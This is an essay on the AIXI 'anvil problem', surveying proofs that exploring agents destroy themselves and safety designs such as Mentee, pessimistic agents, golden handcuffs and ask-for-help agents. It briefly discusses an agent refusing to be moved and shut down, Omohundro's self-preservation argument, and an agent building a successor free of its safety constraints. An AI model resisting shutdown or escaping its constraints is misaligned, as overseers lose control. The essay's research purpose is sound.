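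They assume that the real world contains no heaven, meaning that the agent's value does not come arbitrarily close to the maximum again and again, though the agent may still get the maximum reward now and then. Their main tool is a lemma called "Try Everything".

Suppose a strongly asymptotically optimal robot passes an anvil every morning and never drops it on itself. Now imagine a world that is identical to the real one until the robot first drops the anvil on itself, and then gives the maximum reward forever. This world is computable, because its program needs only the real world's program and a check for whether the robot has dropped the anvil. The robot never does, so it receives the same percepts and behaves the same way in both worlds.

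In the imaginary world, dropping the anvil would be worth 1 every morning, the most that any policy can achieve. A robot that never drops it never reaches heaven, so its value stays some way below 1 and the gap never closes. But an asymptotically optimal robot has to close the gap in every computable world, including this one, so it must drop the anvil.

If the robot survives and stops after two drops, an imaginary world where heaven begins with the third drop leads to the same contradiction. The robot therefore has to keep dropping anvils for as long as it keeps finding them. Lifting and dropping an anvil takes several steps, so the proof goes through the plan one step at a time. It shows first that the robot must keep making the first move, then that it must keep following the first move with the second, and so on. At each stage, heaven is exactly one action away from the point where the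 robot would give up. The lemma covers plans of any length that a program can carry out, starting from any recognizable situation that keeps recurring.

Suppose such a situation keeps coming up, and some fixed plan would destroy the robot from there with a probability of at least one in ten. By the lemma, the robot carries out the plan again and again. Its chance of being intact after $n$ separate attempts is at most $0.9^n$, as in the crane example, and this goes to zero. The robot can avoid destruction only if these situations stop coming up. So with probability 1, it is either destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues call being incapacitated. They prove a similar but slightly weaker result for agents that are only weakly asymptotically optimal.

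Some agents can be incapacitated without losing much. A chess program plays just as well without being able to destroy itself, and a robot bolted to a bench in a padded room would satisfy the theorem from the start. But an agent acting in the wider world would lose a great deal. Cohen and colleagues point out that mental hospitals treat even a pen as something a patient could use to destroy herself. An agent that could never get hold of anything as dangerous as a pen could do very little.

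The paper deliberately leaves "destruction" undefined because the theorem covers any event. A reader could take it to mean that all later rewards are zero, or that the agent's actions no longer affect its percepts. The paper also suggests defining it by what a person would answer if shown the agent's history and asked whether the agent seemed to have been destroyed. The theorem doesn't say when the event will happen. An agent might be useful for centuries first, so the result is a clearer objection to the standard than to any particular machine.

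The known agents that meet the standard all behave this way. One uses Thompson sampling, which means it picks a hypothesis at random and acts on it for a while. It rules out a false hypothesis that predicts a better outcome by testing it. This is safe if the test is pulling a lever, but it kills the agent if the test is dropping an anvil on itself. Two others, BayesExp and Inq, explore when they expect to learn a lot from it, and they do so less and less often but never stop for good.

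A simpler agent, which acts at random with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, would explore less persistently. If a reward were available only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the agent would explore at those steps only once in total, on average, since ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … adds up to 1. It would therefore fail the standard in some environments.

One of the three writers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something enormous. Bensinger imagined an AIXI that expects to gain the power of flight once its body is gone. An asymptotically optimal agent has to jump even without that expectation, because flying is possible in some computable world and the agent's guarantee covers that world too. Yudkowsky's remark about dropping an anvil just to see what happens therefore fits these agents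 better than AIXI.

### Why AIXI may stop exploring

The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI because AIXI is not asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, a result Leike and Hutter attribute to Laurent Orseau. AIXI can decide that learning something isn't worth the reward it would lose by exploring.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified Bayesian agent that has two actions. Action 0 always brings a reward of ½. Action 1 brings 0 until some unknown step $i$, and 1 from then on. The agent gives a probability of one half to the possibility that action 1 never starts to pay, and spreads the other half over the possible starting steps, with a weight of

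$$w(\nu_i) = \frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$$

for a start at step $i$. Step 0 gets a quarter, step 1 a twelfth, step 2 a twenty-fourth, and so on. The agent discounts by ten per cent a step, and its values are on the same scale as its rewards.

At the very beginning, it makes sense to try action 1 once. There is a probability of one quarter that it pays from the start, which is worth 1. Otherwise the agent loses one step's reward and goes back to action 0, which is worth 0.45. The average is

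$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.45 = 0.5875,$$

which is more than the 0.5 for never trying.

Now suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting step up to 100. The starting steps that remain share a weight of only 1 in 103, and the other 102 parts lie with the hypothesis that action 1 will never pay. Another try is then worth at most

$$\tfrac{102}{103} \times 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103} \times 1 \approx 0.455,$$

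which is less than 0.5. The agent gives up on action 1 for good. If action 1 in fact starts to pay at step 200, the agent will earn half of what it could for the rest of its life, and it will never know. This is why it is not asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues think that giving up like this is reasonable behaviour, given what happens to agents that don't. Their own proposal is an agent that leaves its exploring to a mentor.

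The anonymous specialist in Bensinger's discussion similarly called it a blessing that AIXI is not guaranteed to come close to the best possible behaviour in every environment. He noted that AIXI explores no more than is strictly rational, and thought this might make it easier to raise than a human teenager. It might settle permanently on a picture of the world that fits everything it sees, even if acting differently would reveal that the picture is false. This could be the best outcome available to a robot that lives near a cliff.

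The example is less reassuring when exploring can kill the agent. The agent that gave up at step 100 had tried action 1 and survived. Suppose that trying action 1 too early is fatal. An agent that knows this values the first try at only $0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0 = 0.25$, so it never tries. But if the agent expects to lose only one reward when a try fails, it still values the first try at 0.5875 and tries action 1 at its first opportunity. AIXI can stop exploring, but it has the most to gain from exploring at the start of its life, when it knows least about what might kill it.

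### A problem for every learner

This problem isn't specific to Cartesian agents. V_V, the commenter who suggested that AIXI's hypotheses could contain an AGENT, made this his main objection to Bensinger. He argued that an agent has to learn because its model of the world is inaccurate, and that if some actions are irreversible, it will sometimes take one by mistake, whether or not it can represent itself. The specialist agreed. He wrote that AIXI might drop an anvil before learning that anvils are dangerous, but so might any learning agent, including a person, whether or not it knows its own algorithm.

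Cohen and colleagues write that much of the theory of learning agents covers only ergodic environments, in which a suitable policy can get from any state to any other. A robot in such a world can always get back to where it was, so no mistake is fatal and it can safely try everything. This assumption is riskier than most. An algorithm designed for one kind of measurement noise often does only slightly worse with another kind, but one designed for a world without traps may fail completely in a world that has them.

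The best-known guarantee for agents like AIXI has a similar gap. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, quoted by Bensinger, says that the agent's average reward approaches that of an agent that knows the true environment, for every environment in its class, provided that some policy can achieve this for the whole class. A class that contains traps may have no such policy. Suppose a robot must go through one of two identical doors. In one possible world, a well-paid job is behind the left door and a deep shaft is behind the right one. In another, the two are swapped. Whatever policy the robot follows, it has at least an even chance of falling down the shaft in one of the two worlds. Knowing its own circuits perfectly wouldn't help, because the robot needs to know what is behind each door.

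This is why V_V wanted designers to give machines something like people's inborn knowledge of danger. He thought teaching a machine to represent itself would be the easier part once it had that knowledge.

### Ignorance and bias

Bensinger accepts that lack of data can kill any agent. He had argued that a better design than AIXI must be possible, since people don't drop anvils on their own heads. Cyan replied that his own children would have been maimed or killed long ago by that sort of mistake if their parents hadn't watched them. Bensinger agreed, adding that an agent may need to see itself as part of the world to reason well about changes to itself, but that it also needs other things, such as plenty of representative data.

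Bensinger answers the general objection with his distinction between a newborn's ignorance and a Cartesian agent's bias. To separate the two, he compares AIXI with AIμ, an agent that knows the true environment from the start and so makes no mistakes from lack of data. It is unfair to blame AIXI for falling short of AIμ, since no physical machine could know everything. But he thinks no amount of computing power or representative data would correct the mistakes that come from AIXI's prior.

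We could test this by giving a Cartesian agent and an embedded agent the same data and seeing whether they treat their first anvil differently. Suppose both want only reward, and the embedded agent works as Bensinger hopes, so each of its hypotheses describes a physical universe and a bridge from a particular chip to the agent's experiences. A mistake that both agents make comes from ignorance, while one that only the Cartesian agent makes comes from its prior.

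Two robots have spent ten minutes in an empty room, and neither has seen anything fall or break. The embedded robot may be able to consider that a chip produces its experiences, but it doesn't know which chip, or that anvils crush chips. Either robot might drop the anvil, and V_V is right about both.

The crane example has the same result. If both robots think the crane is equally likely to be risky or safe, both take the shortcut and grow more confident with every trip they survive. The embedded robot knows that a brick would end its experiences, but it can't infer from this how often bricks fall.

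Now suppose both robots have had years of physics lessons and face an anvil big enough to flatten them completely. The embedded robot expects its chip to stop working and its rewards to stop with it. The Cartesian robot, if Cyan is right, expects its wires to go dead and its reward to fall to zero. Neither has observed what follows its own destruction, so each relies on simplicity to rule out exceptions. A bridge that jumps from the crushed chip to some other object takes extra bits to specify, as does a Cartesian program that keeps producing pictures after the robot is destroyed, so both robots leave the anvil alone.

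The two differ when the damage is more precise. Suppose the robot could drill through its own processor without damaging the camera, the motors or any of the wiring. A Cartesian hypothesis has to specify where the agent's choices enter the physical world, and a simple rule is that the agent chooses the voltage on the wire leading out of the processor. A program with this rule still sets that voltage after the processor has been drilled through, so it predicts that the arm will keep responding to the agent's choices and that rewards will keep arriving.

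The program needs a further condition, such as "only while the processor is intact", to predict that the arm will stop. The processor has always been intact, so nothing in the robot's history favours the longer program. If the condition takes 20 bits, the longer program has about a millionth of the weight of the simpler one. V_V's programs that hand control to an AGENT would also predict the danger, but they have to include a good imitation of AIXI, which could make them much longer. Suppose the processor uses so much electricity that the robot expects to earn 0.52 a step without it and 0.5 with it. The Cartesian robot then values drilling at about 52 and not drilling at about 50, so it drills. In the embedded robot's simplest universe, the processor produces the voltage by ordinary physics. The embedded robot therefore expects the arm to stop, values drilling at 0 and leaves the drill alone.

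| Situation | Cartesian robot | Embedded robot | Source of any mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| First anvil, after ten minutes in an empty room | May drop it | May drop it | Ignorance |
| Crane that is equally likely to be risky or safe | Takes the shortcut | Takes the shortcut | Ignorance |
| Anvil that would flatten everything, after years of physics | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone | None |
| Drill that would ruin only the processor, after years of physics | May use it | Leaves it alone | Bias |

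The drill example supports Bensinger's distinction. The two robots have the same data and the same goal, but only the Cartesian one destroys itself. More lessons of the same kind wouldn't save it, because the simple rule and the longer one would predict them equally well. But the bias is narrower than the anvil story suggests. It is more about where the robot's choices come from than about death, and it matters only for damage that hits the processor and misses the rest of the robot, which a falling anvil would seldom do.

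Bensinger's claim that no amount of data would help also seems too strong for hardened AIXI, the version that recalculates its past choices. Varied, harmless tampering could give it evidence that its choices reach the wire only through a working processor, a rule that applies to drills as well as magnets.

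## Learning from teachers and from the destruction of others

An agent can't learn from its own fatal mistake, but anybody watching can. Most people who fear cliffs have never fallen off one. They have heard of somebody who did, or an adult once pulled them back from the edge.

### Watching a twin

In the comments on Bensinger's essay, matheist proposed putting several identical agents in a room. Each has a camera and a mirror, so it can see that the others look and move as it does, and a socket through which it can read the others' observations and rewards. After some years, matheist thought, one of them might find that the shortest program for everything it sees computes its own percepts the same way it computes the other agents'. The experimenters then drop an anvil on one agent. The others plug in, read garbage where its observations and rewards used to be, and conclude that they should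 avoid anvils.

Another commenter, cromulented, had already objected to a simpler version of the idea. If robot A watches an anvil crush robot B, A keeps receiving input, and B's destruction is the same kind of input to A as any other.

In the essay, Bensinger says he thinks of himself as one mind among many, so when he sees other people die or suffer brain damage, he can draw conclusions about himself. He says AIXI can't do this, because none of its hypotheses describes a whole AIXI. Two physically identical AIXIs could never fully understand each other, and neither could reason directly from the other's computations to its own.

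Reflective oracles remove part of this difficulty by letting an agent have an exact hypothesis about its twin, but they don't make the agent count itself among the machines it observes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that even Self-AIXI, which models its own policy, does not consider itself part of the environment.

But A may not need to think of itself as one of the robots, as long as it can predict its own percepts. Suppose there are eight robots, and A has learned that each stream of percepts comes from one robot's wires. A's own percepts are the eighth stream. The engineers crush three of the other robots, and each time the crushed robot's stream goes blank and its reward falls to zero. This rules out every hypothesis in which crushing is good for robots in general. The remaining hypotheses either treat all eight streams alike or make an exception for the eighth.

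A program with the exception needs extra bits to specify what the eighth stream will show once its wires are flat. (It needs no extra bits for the number eight, which it already uses to find A's percepts.) If the exception takes ten bits, the program has about a thousandth of the weight of the common rule. Crushing more robots would not change this ratio, but it is already small enough to keep A away from the anvil. So A can learn from the other robots' destruction through correlation alone, provided that a dead reward wire reads as zero.

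Correlation is less helpful with the drill that ruins only the processor. If the engineers use it on B, B's arm hangs still and its reward falls. A can explain this by saying that a robot's arm follows its choices and that B has stopped making any. But A never stops making choices in any of its own hypotheses, so it can still expect its arm to keep moving after its processor is drilled. In this case, Bensinger seems to be right that AIXI can't put itself in its twin's place.

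matheist also remarked that people who believe in souls still generalize from others without much trouble. That is true, but people also have teachers, who are cheaper than a supply of spare robots.

### Mentee

Cohen and colleagues proved that an agent guaranteed to explore enough will end up destroyed or incapacitated. They designed an agent called Mentee that leaves its exploring to a mentor. The mentor might be a person or a program that its owners already trust, and it doesn't have to be an expert.

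Mentee starts with two sets of weights, one over possible environments and one over possible policies the mentor might be following. At each step it works out how much it could expect to learn if the mentor took over for a while. For a period of $m$ steps, this expected information gain is

$$V^{\text{IG}}_{m} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\nu,\pi} w_{\text{after}}(\nu,\pi)\,\log\frac{w_{\text{after}}(\nu,\pi)}{w_{\text{now}}(\nu,\pi)}\right],$$

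where $w(\nu,\pi)$ is the weight on environment $\nu$ combined with mentor policy $\pi$. If Mentee is torn equally between two possibilities and the mentor's next few actions would settle the question, the expected gain is one bit. If it is already 99 per cent sure, the gain is only about 0.08 bits. The more Mentee expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. Otherwise it does what AIXI would do and maximizes expected reward.

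Cohen and colleagues proved that, with probability 1, the chance of deferring goes to zero and the value of Mentee's policy comes to match or exceed the mentor's. They assume that both the true environment and the mentor's policy are among Mentee's hypotheses, that Mentee gives little weight to the very distant future, and that its prior has finite entropy, which means there is only a finite amount for it to learn. If Mentee kept deferring with some fixed probability, it would eventually gain more information than that finite amount, which is impossible.

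They tested an approximation of Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid with walls, traps and dispensers. A dispenser gave a reward of 1 three times out of four. An agent that entered a trap received −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7 per cent of its steps.

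A plain reward maximizer like AIXI, which the experiment did not include, would probably have avoided the traps too. All the learning agents started with a prior that an unseen square was equally likely to be empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. Walking onto one therefore had an expected reward of at most $0.25 \times (-30) + 0.75 \times 0.75$, or about −7 a step, so a reward maximizer would hardly have left its starting square. The designers had put the danger into the prior, and the mentor supplied the knowledge of where it was safe to walk.

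Mentee's prior about a real anvil may be wrong, which would leave Mentee with little protection. Cohen and colleagues say that only its exploration is safe, and that it could still destroy itself when acting on its own beliefs. If it thinks the anvil will set it free, it will drop the anvil at the first step on which it doesn't defer to the mentor. Watching the mentor walk around the anvil a thousand times won't correct this belief. Mentee keeps its beliefs about the mentor separate from its beliefs about the world, so it gets excellent evidence that the mentor avoids anvils but no evidence that anvils are dangerous.

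The performance guarantee doesn't help either because, like asymptotic optimality, it counts only from Mentee's current position, even if that is under an anvil.

### An advisor who never enters a trap

The agent can treat the mentor's caution as evidence about the world if it assumes that the mentor has a reason for it. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) studies an agent that makes this assumption. Each of the agent's hypotheses pairs a world with a mentor who, in that world, never enters a trap and always has at least a small probability of taking the best action.

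Delegating to an advisor solves the problem of the two identical doors, one leading to a well-paid job and the other to a deep shaft. The agent has two hypotheses. In the first, the job is on the left and the advisor never goes right. The second is the reverse. Neither door is safe under both hypotheses, so the agent delegates. The advisor goes left, so the agent drops the second hypothesis and can go left by itself from then on.

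In general, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, according to its weight, and follows the best policy for it. It takes an action itself only if the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. Otherwise it delegates to the advisor. The agent drops hypotheses whose probability has become very small, so there is a slight risk that it drops the true one. Kosoy proved that as the agent plans further ahead, its loss compared with following the best possible policy from the start shrinks toward zero as a share of the total reward. An agent that had fallen down the shaft would lose too much reward to meet this bound. The number of delegations grows roughly as the fourth root of the planning horizon, so a horizon 10,000 times longer needs about ten times as many.

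The proof requires a finite number of states, actions and hypotheses, and the bounds get worse as the number of hypotheses grows. AIXI has infinitely many hypotheses, so the result doesn't apply to it. Kosoy also states that no agent can avoid traps without prior knowledge, and that letting a person supply this knowledge through their actions is attractive because human knowledge is hard to write down as mathematics.

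### Assuming the worst

One of the AIXI specialists who commented on Bensinger's work in 2014 briefly suggested another approach. Theorists had already defined an optimistic AIXI, which explores eagerly. The specialist thought a pessimistic AIXI might be really easy to control and still very capable, though somebody would have to prompt it a little to get it to do anything.

Cohen and Hutter (2020) developed such an agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. It selects its hypotheses in order of weight, starting with the highest, until their combined weight exceeds a fraction $\beta$ of the total. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case performance across those hypotheses.

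Suppose a robot holding an anvil earns a reward of 0.5 per step. It assigns 60 per cent probability to the hypothesis that dropping the anvil on itself will raise the reward to 1, 30 per cent to a rise to 0.6, and 10 per cent to zero reward for ever. AIXI would drop the anvil because the expected reward is 0.78 per step, which is more than 0.5. A pessimistic agent with $\beta = 0.85$ considers only the first two hypotheses, so its worst case is 0.6 and it also drops the anvil. With $\beta = 0.95$, it must also consider the third hypothesis, so its worst case is 0 and it does not drop the anvil.

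A pessimistic agent would never try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter gave it a mentor. The agent defers when the mentor could do much better according to a randomly chosen pair of hypotheses, one about the world and one about the mentor. It also defers when every action has a worst case of zero. Like Mentee, it comes to perform at least as well as the mentor and defers less and less often. It can also outperform the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of ½, the agent learns to prefer the first.

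Unlike Mentee, this agent has a safety guarantee for the steps it takes on its own. Let $E$ be any event that a program can recognize from the history within certain limits of time and memory. The probability that the agent is never the first to make $E$ happen is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)},$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the starting weight of the true world. To prove this, Cohen and Hutter imagine a world $\mu_E$ that is identical to the true one until $E$ happens and gives zero reward ever after. Until then the two worlds predict the same percepts, so their relative weight stays at $c_E$, however long the agent lives. If $\beta$ is high enough, $\mu_E$ is always among the worlds the agent considers, and the worst case of causing $E$ is zero.

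This is the same kind of hell that Leike and Hutter put into their dogmatic prior, but here nobody has to list the forbidden acts, because the hypothesis class already contains a hell for every event of the required kind. Pessimism makes the agent take all of these hells seriously. This protects the agent from the drill as well as the anvil, even if it still thinks its arm would probably keep moving without a processor.

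The required pessimism can be extreme. If the true world starts with a weight of one in a million and $c_E$ is one in a thousand, 99 per cent safety requires $1-\beta$ to be at most $10^{-11}$. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a long time first, so that the true world gains weight. If its weight reached one tenth, $1-\beta$ could be as large as $10^{-6}$.

### Golden handcuffs

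The most recent agent of this kind is simpler. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) modify AIXI so that it believes rewards could fall as low as $-L$, for some large $L$, although the real rewards lie between 0 and 1. Once the agent has received good rewards for a while, it believes it has little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. A mentor takes over whenever the best value the agent can expect falls to −1 or below.

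With $L = 1{,}000$, a probability of 0.2 per cent on a reward of $-L$ for ever is enough to bring in the mentor, even if the agent expects the maximum reward otherwise. Such probabilities arise at moments that a short program can pick out as new, such as the first time the robot raises an anvil above its head. The universal prior gives some weight to worlds where everything changes at exactly that moment. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that if

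$$L \geq 2^{K(E)+C},$$

where $K(E)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes $E$ and $C$ is a constant, the agent never causes $E$ until a mentor has done so. For the 2020 agent this was only probable.

The agent also consults its mentors at random times, less and less often. It does about as well as the best mentor could from the same position, except on a fraction of its steps that shrinks toward zero.

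The safety is expensive. Ebtekar and Cohen show that the expected number of times the agent hands over for safety is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}.$$

If the event is so simple that $K(E)+C$ is only 20, the discount is one per cent a step, and the true world takes 1,000 bits to describe, the bound is about 73 billion. At one step a second, that is 2,300 years of work for a mentor. Every extra bit in the event's description doubles the bound. The actual number could be far smaller, and they say that only experiments can show whether a useful balance between safety and performance exists.

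They also warn that the agent might build a successor without handcuffs, which a mentor might be powerless to stop.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar places

The agents based on AIXI treat a situation as new when a short program can single it out. A more ordinary approach is to measure its similarity to earlier situations. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes each situation by $n$ numbers and assumes that what is safe in one situation is probably safe in a similar one. Before acting, the agent looks for the most similar earlier situation in which it asked the mentor and the mentor took the action it is now considering. If that situation is not similar enough, the agent asks again.

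They proved that the agent's average loss per step, compared with a mentor who starts from the same place, goes to zero, and so does the rate at which it asks for help. The agent doesn't use its rewards and needs no theory of what it is or how it could be destroyed. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) proposed an earlier version of the model, in which the agent's only aim was to avoid disaster.

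The number of questions grows roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ over $T$ steps, where $n$ is how many numbers the agent needs to describe its situation. Leaving out constants, an agent that needs one number asks about 32,000 times in a million steps, and one that needs ten asks more than 530,000 times. A camera image contains millions of numbers. The agent also needs a reliable measure of similarity. Lifting an anvil over one's head looks much like lifting a box onto a shelf, and a robot that treats them as similar won't ask. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that detecting unfamiliar situations reliably is a major open problem.

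*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) models an agent that has no mentor but can decline to act whenever a situation looks unfamiliar. The model assumes that declining is always safe, and the agent starts with a previously learned policy that works well in familiar situations, so its caution still comes from outside. The safety assumption may fail for a robot halfway up a ladder, which may have no safe way of doing nothing.

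| Agent | What the teacher must do | Other main assumptions | Protection from fatal acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentee (Cohen and colleagues) | Explore safely | True world and mentor's policy among the hypotheses | Only while the mentor is acting |
| Delegating agent (Kosoy) | Never enter a trap, sometimes act optimally | Finitely many states, actions and hypotheses | Small total loss, counted from the start |
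| Pessimist (Cohen and Hutter) | Never cause the event | As for Mentee, and a program can recognize the event within set limits | Probably never the first to cause it |
| Golden handcuffs (Ebtekar and Cohen) | Never cause the event | True world among the hypotheses, simple event, large enough $L$ | Never the first to cause it |
| Asking for help (Plaut and colleagues) | Answer when asked | Similar situations are similarly safe, and the agent can measure similarity | Nearly as good as the mentor's |

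### Parents

Cohen and colleagues compare their mentor to a parent. For years, parents try to keep a child's surroundings close to ergodic, so that she can explore without doing anything irreversible. They let her risk a broken arm but not a broken neck. By the time she leaves home, she should know enough to judge which unknown things are too dangerous to try, and she has to judge correctly for the rest of her life. Cohen and colleagues think artificial agents may need a theory of parenting too.

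The results above are a beginning of one, and they give AIXI's defenders solid support. Mentee, the pessimist and the agent in golden handcuffs are all Cartesian, since their hypotheses take their actions as input from outside. The last two can still avoid fatal acts they have never tried, under explicit assumptions. So being Cartesian does not by itself make such mistakes unavoidable.

But none of these agents discovers the danger for itself. The mentor avoids anvils because people have seen what heavy objects do to bodies, or because humans evolved to avoid them. The agent learns the mentor's caution without learning the reason for it. A child eventually learns why her parents held her back from the road, and can apply that reason to a railway line. The agent in golden handcuffs would also stop at the railway line, but it would stop at a harmless footpath too if it had never seen one.

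Bensinger objected that dependence on supervisors would protect a Cartesian agent only from hazards they had foreseen, and would limit its ability to outperform people. The first objection is fair if the supervisor is a trainer with a punishment button, but a mentor can protect the agent from a danger just by avoiding it, without recognizing it. Cohen and colleagues note that a person may never carry out some deadly sequence of actions simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar, without knowing that it is deadly. If no mentor has ever taken the robot into a room full of corrosive gas, a sufficiently pessimistic robot won't go in by itself, even if nobody in the laboratory knows what the gas does to processors. But if a mentor has taken it in even once, unaware of the danger, the robot has a precedent for entering and is no longer protected.

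Bensinger's worry about outperforming people holds up better. Ebtekar and Cohen concede that their agent can't tell good novelties from bad ones. The condition that keeps the robot from being the first to drop an anvil on itself also keeps it from being the first to achieve something that is beyond all its mentors and that a short program can recognize. They suggest using more adventurous mentors, if somebody can verify that those mentors are safe.

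## What each side has conceded and what still divides them

Bensinger published his worry about supervised agents in 2014, eleven years after the argument over AIXI's missing self-model began. Both sides have since conceded some points. They still disagree about some facts and about what anyone should expect of AIXI.

### The record

In 2003 Yudkowsky told an AI mailing list that he had a fair test, scored by reward alone, that a person could pass and AIXI*tl* could not. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, guessed that the test involved the unprovable statements of Gödel's theorem. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI*tl* would far outperform people at spotting those. He argued instead that AIXI would earn less reward in situations like the prisoner's dilemma because it could not reason about itself.

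*Anvil Problem* dates Yudkowsky's anvil remark to 15 March 2008, when he was answering the claim that AIXI*tl* would give us a working AI if only we had enough computing time. One reader replied that AIXI*tl* might survive if its builders let it learn physics before giving it full use of its manipulators and access to its own hardware. The reader added that the builders could also write into its prior that all reward would stop unless certain parts of the world stayed intact. So two of the four proposals, the sheltered childhood and the cautious prior, were among the first replies.

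In another early exchange, a critic argued, as in the drill example, that AIXI would expect its choices to keep controlling the robot's output ports after an accident that destroyed the robot but spared the ports. TimFreeman, who later commented on Bensinger's essay, replied much as Cyan would, that exceptions to physics only make a hypothesis longer. He then called the back-and-forth useless and said he should probably do some experiments in Python instead.

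Bensinger began his series of posts in late 2013, and three AIXI researchers sent him anonymous comments. One, mentioned earlier, argued that garbled actions are just another environment. Another called the dialogue good philosophy, but thought its arguments showed no problem up to the human level and so mattered only for an AIXI far beyond human intelligence. The third expected approximations of AIXI to perform very well in the real world, but wasn't sure they were the way to build a general intelligence.

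Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Bensinger at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *Failures of an Embodied AIXI* in 2014. In 2019 Demski and Garrabrant wrote that AIXI does reasonably well in computable environments under some assumptions, but that it is computationally more powerful than those environments.

Wyeth proposed his magnet experiment in 2024 and answered nearly every common criticism of AIXI in a post the following year. In April 2025 Wyeth and Hutter published their paper on AIXI's failures of embeddedness, and in July Wyeth published a post he described as a synthesis of a year and a half of research. The Cartesian model is still in use, and Ebtekar and Cohen based their golden handcuffs agent on it in 2026.

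### The concessions

Bensinger's main concession was that his criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI eventually arrives at a conception of death, but he didn't say that it does. For him, the key question was whether AIXI ever becomes a consistently rational agent.

Soares conceded more, though he may have claimed less to begin with. He wrote that his post was not a condemnation of AIXI, and that an AIXI*tl* with a body would be extraordinarily powerful but not literally ideal. He said Solomonoff's method of learning works very well, but he doubted whether it starts from the right prior.

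Cyan, the statistician who had argued that physics-based programs would teach AIXI about its own destruction, conceded an important point in the comments on Soares's post. Cyan had imagined a program that simulates the whole laboratory, including the robot's circuits, but then noticed that AIXI's choice would still set the voltage on the simulated robot's output wire, as in the drill example. Cyan said that this was the Cartesian boundary.

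The standard definition of AIXI supports Cyan's concession, though Cyan later doubted it after another reader suggested that the definition might work differently. On that reading, the program would simulate the robot forward from its input wire, and AIXI would discard any plan that didn't match what the simulated robot did.

AlexMennen, a critic in the same thread, conceded in return that AIXI's class includes worlds like V_V's, where control passes to an imitation of AIXI, but he still doubted that AIXI would assign them a high probability. He and V_V agreed that permanent mistakes are a problem for every agent, and V_V concluded that they didn't really disagree.

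On the other side, Wyeth originally titled his 2025 post "Rebuttals for ~all criticisms of AIXI". He has since withdrawn that title as a drastic overstatement, and now says that many of the criticisms are roughly correct but insufficiently formal. He grants that AIXI is a dualist, that this is not a realistic model of a robot, and that the original model does not address self-improvement. On the anvil problem, he wrote elsewhere that nobody can assume AIXI would learn to protect itself, but that this does not prove that it would destroy itself. He added that it is reasonable to expect defective behaviour from an agent with a wrong picture of itself.

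Wyeth and Hutter describe AIXI's failures of embeddedness as "commonly asserted" and attempt to prove that they occur. This is an unusual concession from Hutter, who invented AIXI, but it is limited on the anvil problem. The paper concentrates on joint AIXI, which has to predict its own actions, and its main negative result is about learning a simple rule when an adversary picks the actions.

The encyclopedia entry *Anvil Problem* has also softened its position. An early version stated that the missing self-model was not a mere detail left out of an abstraction, but a later version says that from one perspective it is. The early version also quoted Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox, who wrote in 2012 that AIXI would not care if an anvil was about to drop on its head. That is a weaker charge than Yudkowsky's, because an agent that doesn't care about the anvil has no more reason to pick it up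 than to avoid it.

### Safe behaviour or true beliefs

Several commenters on Bensinger's essay thought only behaviour mattered. christopherj suggested an agent whose goal multiplies its score by zero if a certain computer stops working. Such an agent would act as if terrified of death, whether or not it understood the concept. KnaveOfAllTrades argued that a machine's ability to avoid danger should not depend on whether it makes sounds about "me" while doing so. Cyan pointed out that people don't grasp their own deaths much better. Cyan couldn't imagine not existing, but knew that a dead person no longer learns or acts, and thought an AI needed to know no more than that.

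Bensinger's best reply is that true beliefs lead an agent to avoid self-destruction without its builders having to install a fear of it. He cites the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro's argument that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to stay in existence, because it can't pursue the goal otherwise. An agent that understands its situation can work this out for itself. If the builders install only the fear, the agent is much less likely to come to understand its situation.

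Suppose engineers want to move a robot's program to a faster computer and switch the old one off. christopherj's agent would refuse, because it has to keep the old computer running. Another commenter, Quill_McGee, similarly objected that this agent would probably leave the anvil alone but would not improve itself either. An agent that valued the old computer only for what it does would agree to the move.

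But AIXI could also agree to the move if it correctly predicted higher rewards afterwards. To do so, it needs true beliefs about its future percepts, but not about which object in the room it is. The behavioural standard therefore seems right for the anvil, provided it covers untested dangers. Bensinger's standard becomes necessary when the builders want an agent to care about something besides its reward. jimrandomh, who wrote the highest-rated comment, thought AIXI's flaw was that it cared only about reward. On this view, an agent whose goals were about the world rather than a sensory channel could find itself in its model of the world, and the self-modelling problem would vanish.

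### An ideal of reasoning or a plan for a machine

Critics judge AIXI by what its admirers have said about it. Bensinger quotes Hutter's claim that AIXI is the most intelligent environment-independent system possible. If that were true of real machines, building a better AI would just mean approximating AIXI more closely.

Soares designed a game that AIXI*tl* can't win, however large it is and however long it trains. A robot called Rob has cargo worth $1, and another called Omega has cargo worth $100. Omega will swap only if it can see that Rob has committed to the trade, so it reads the first few slots of Rob's memory, which must contain a short program that drops the cargo and does nothing else. A few lines of code written for the purpose can win, but AIXI*tl* fails because it controls Rob's movements and can't rewrite the program in Rob's memory.

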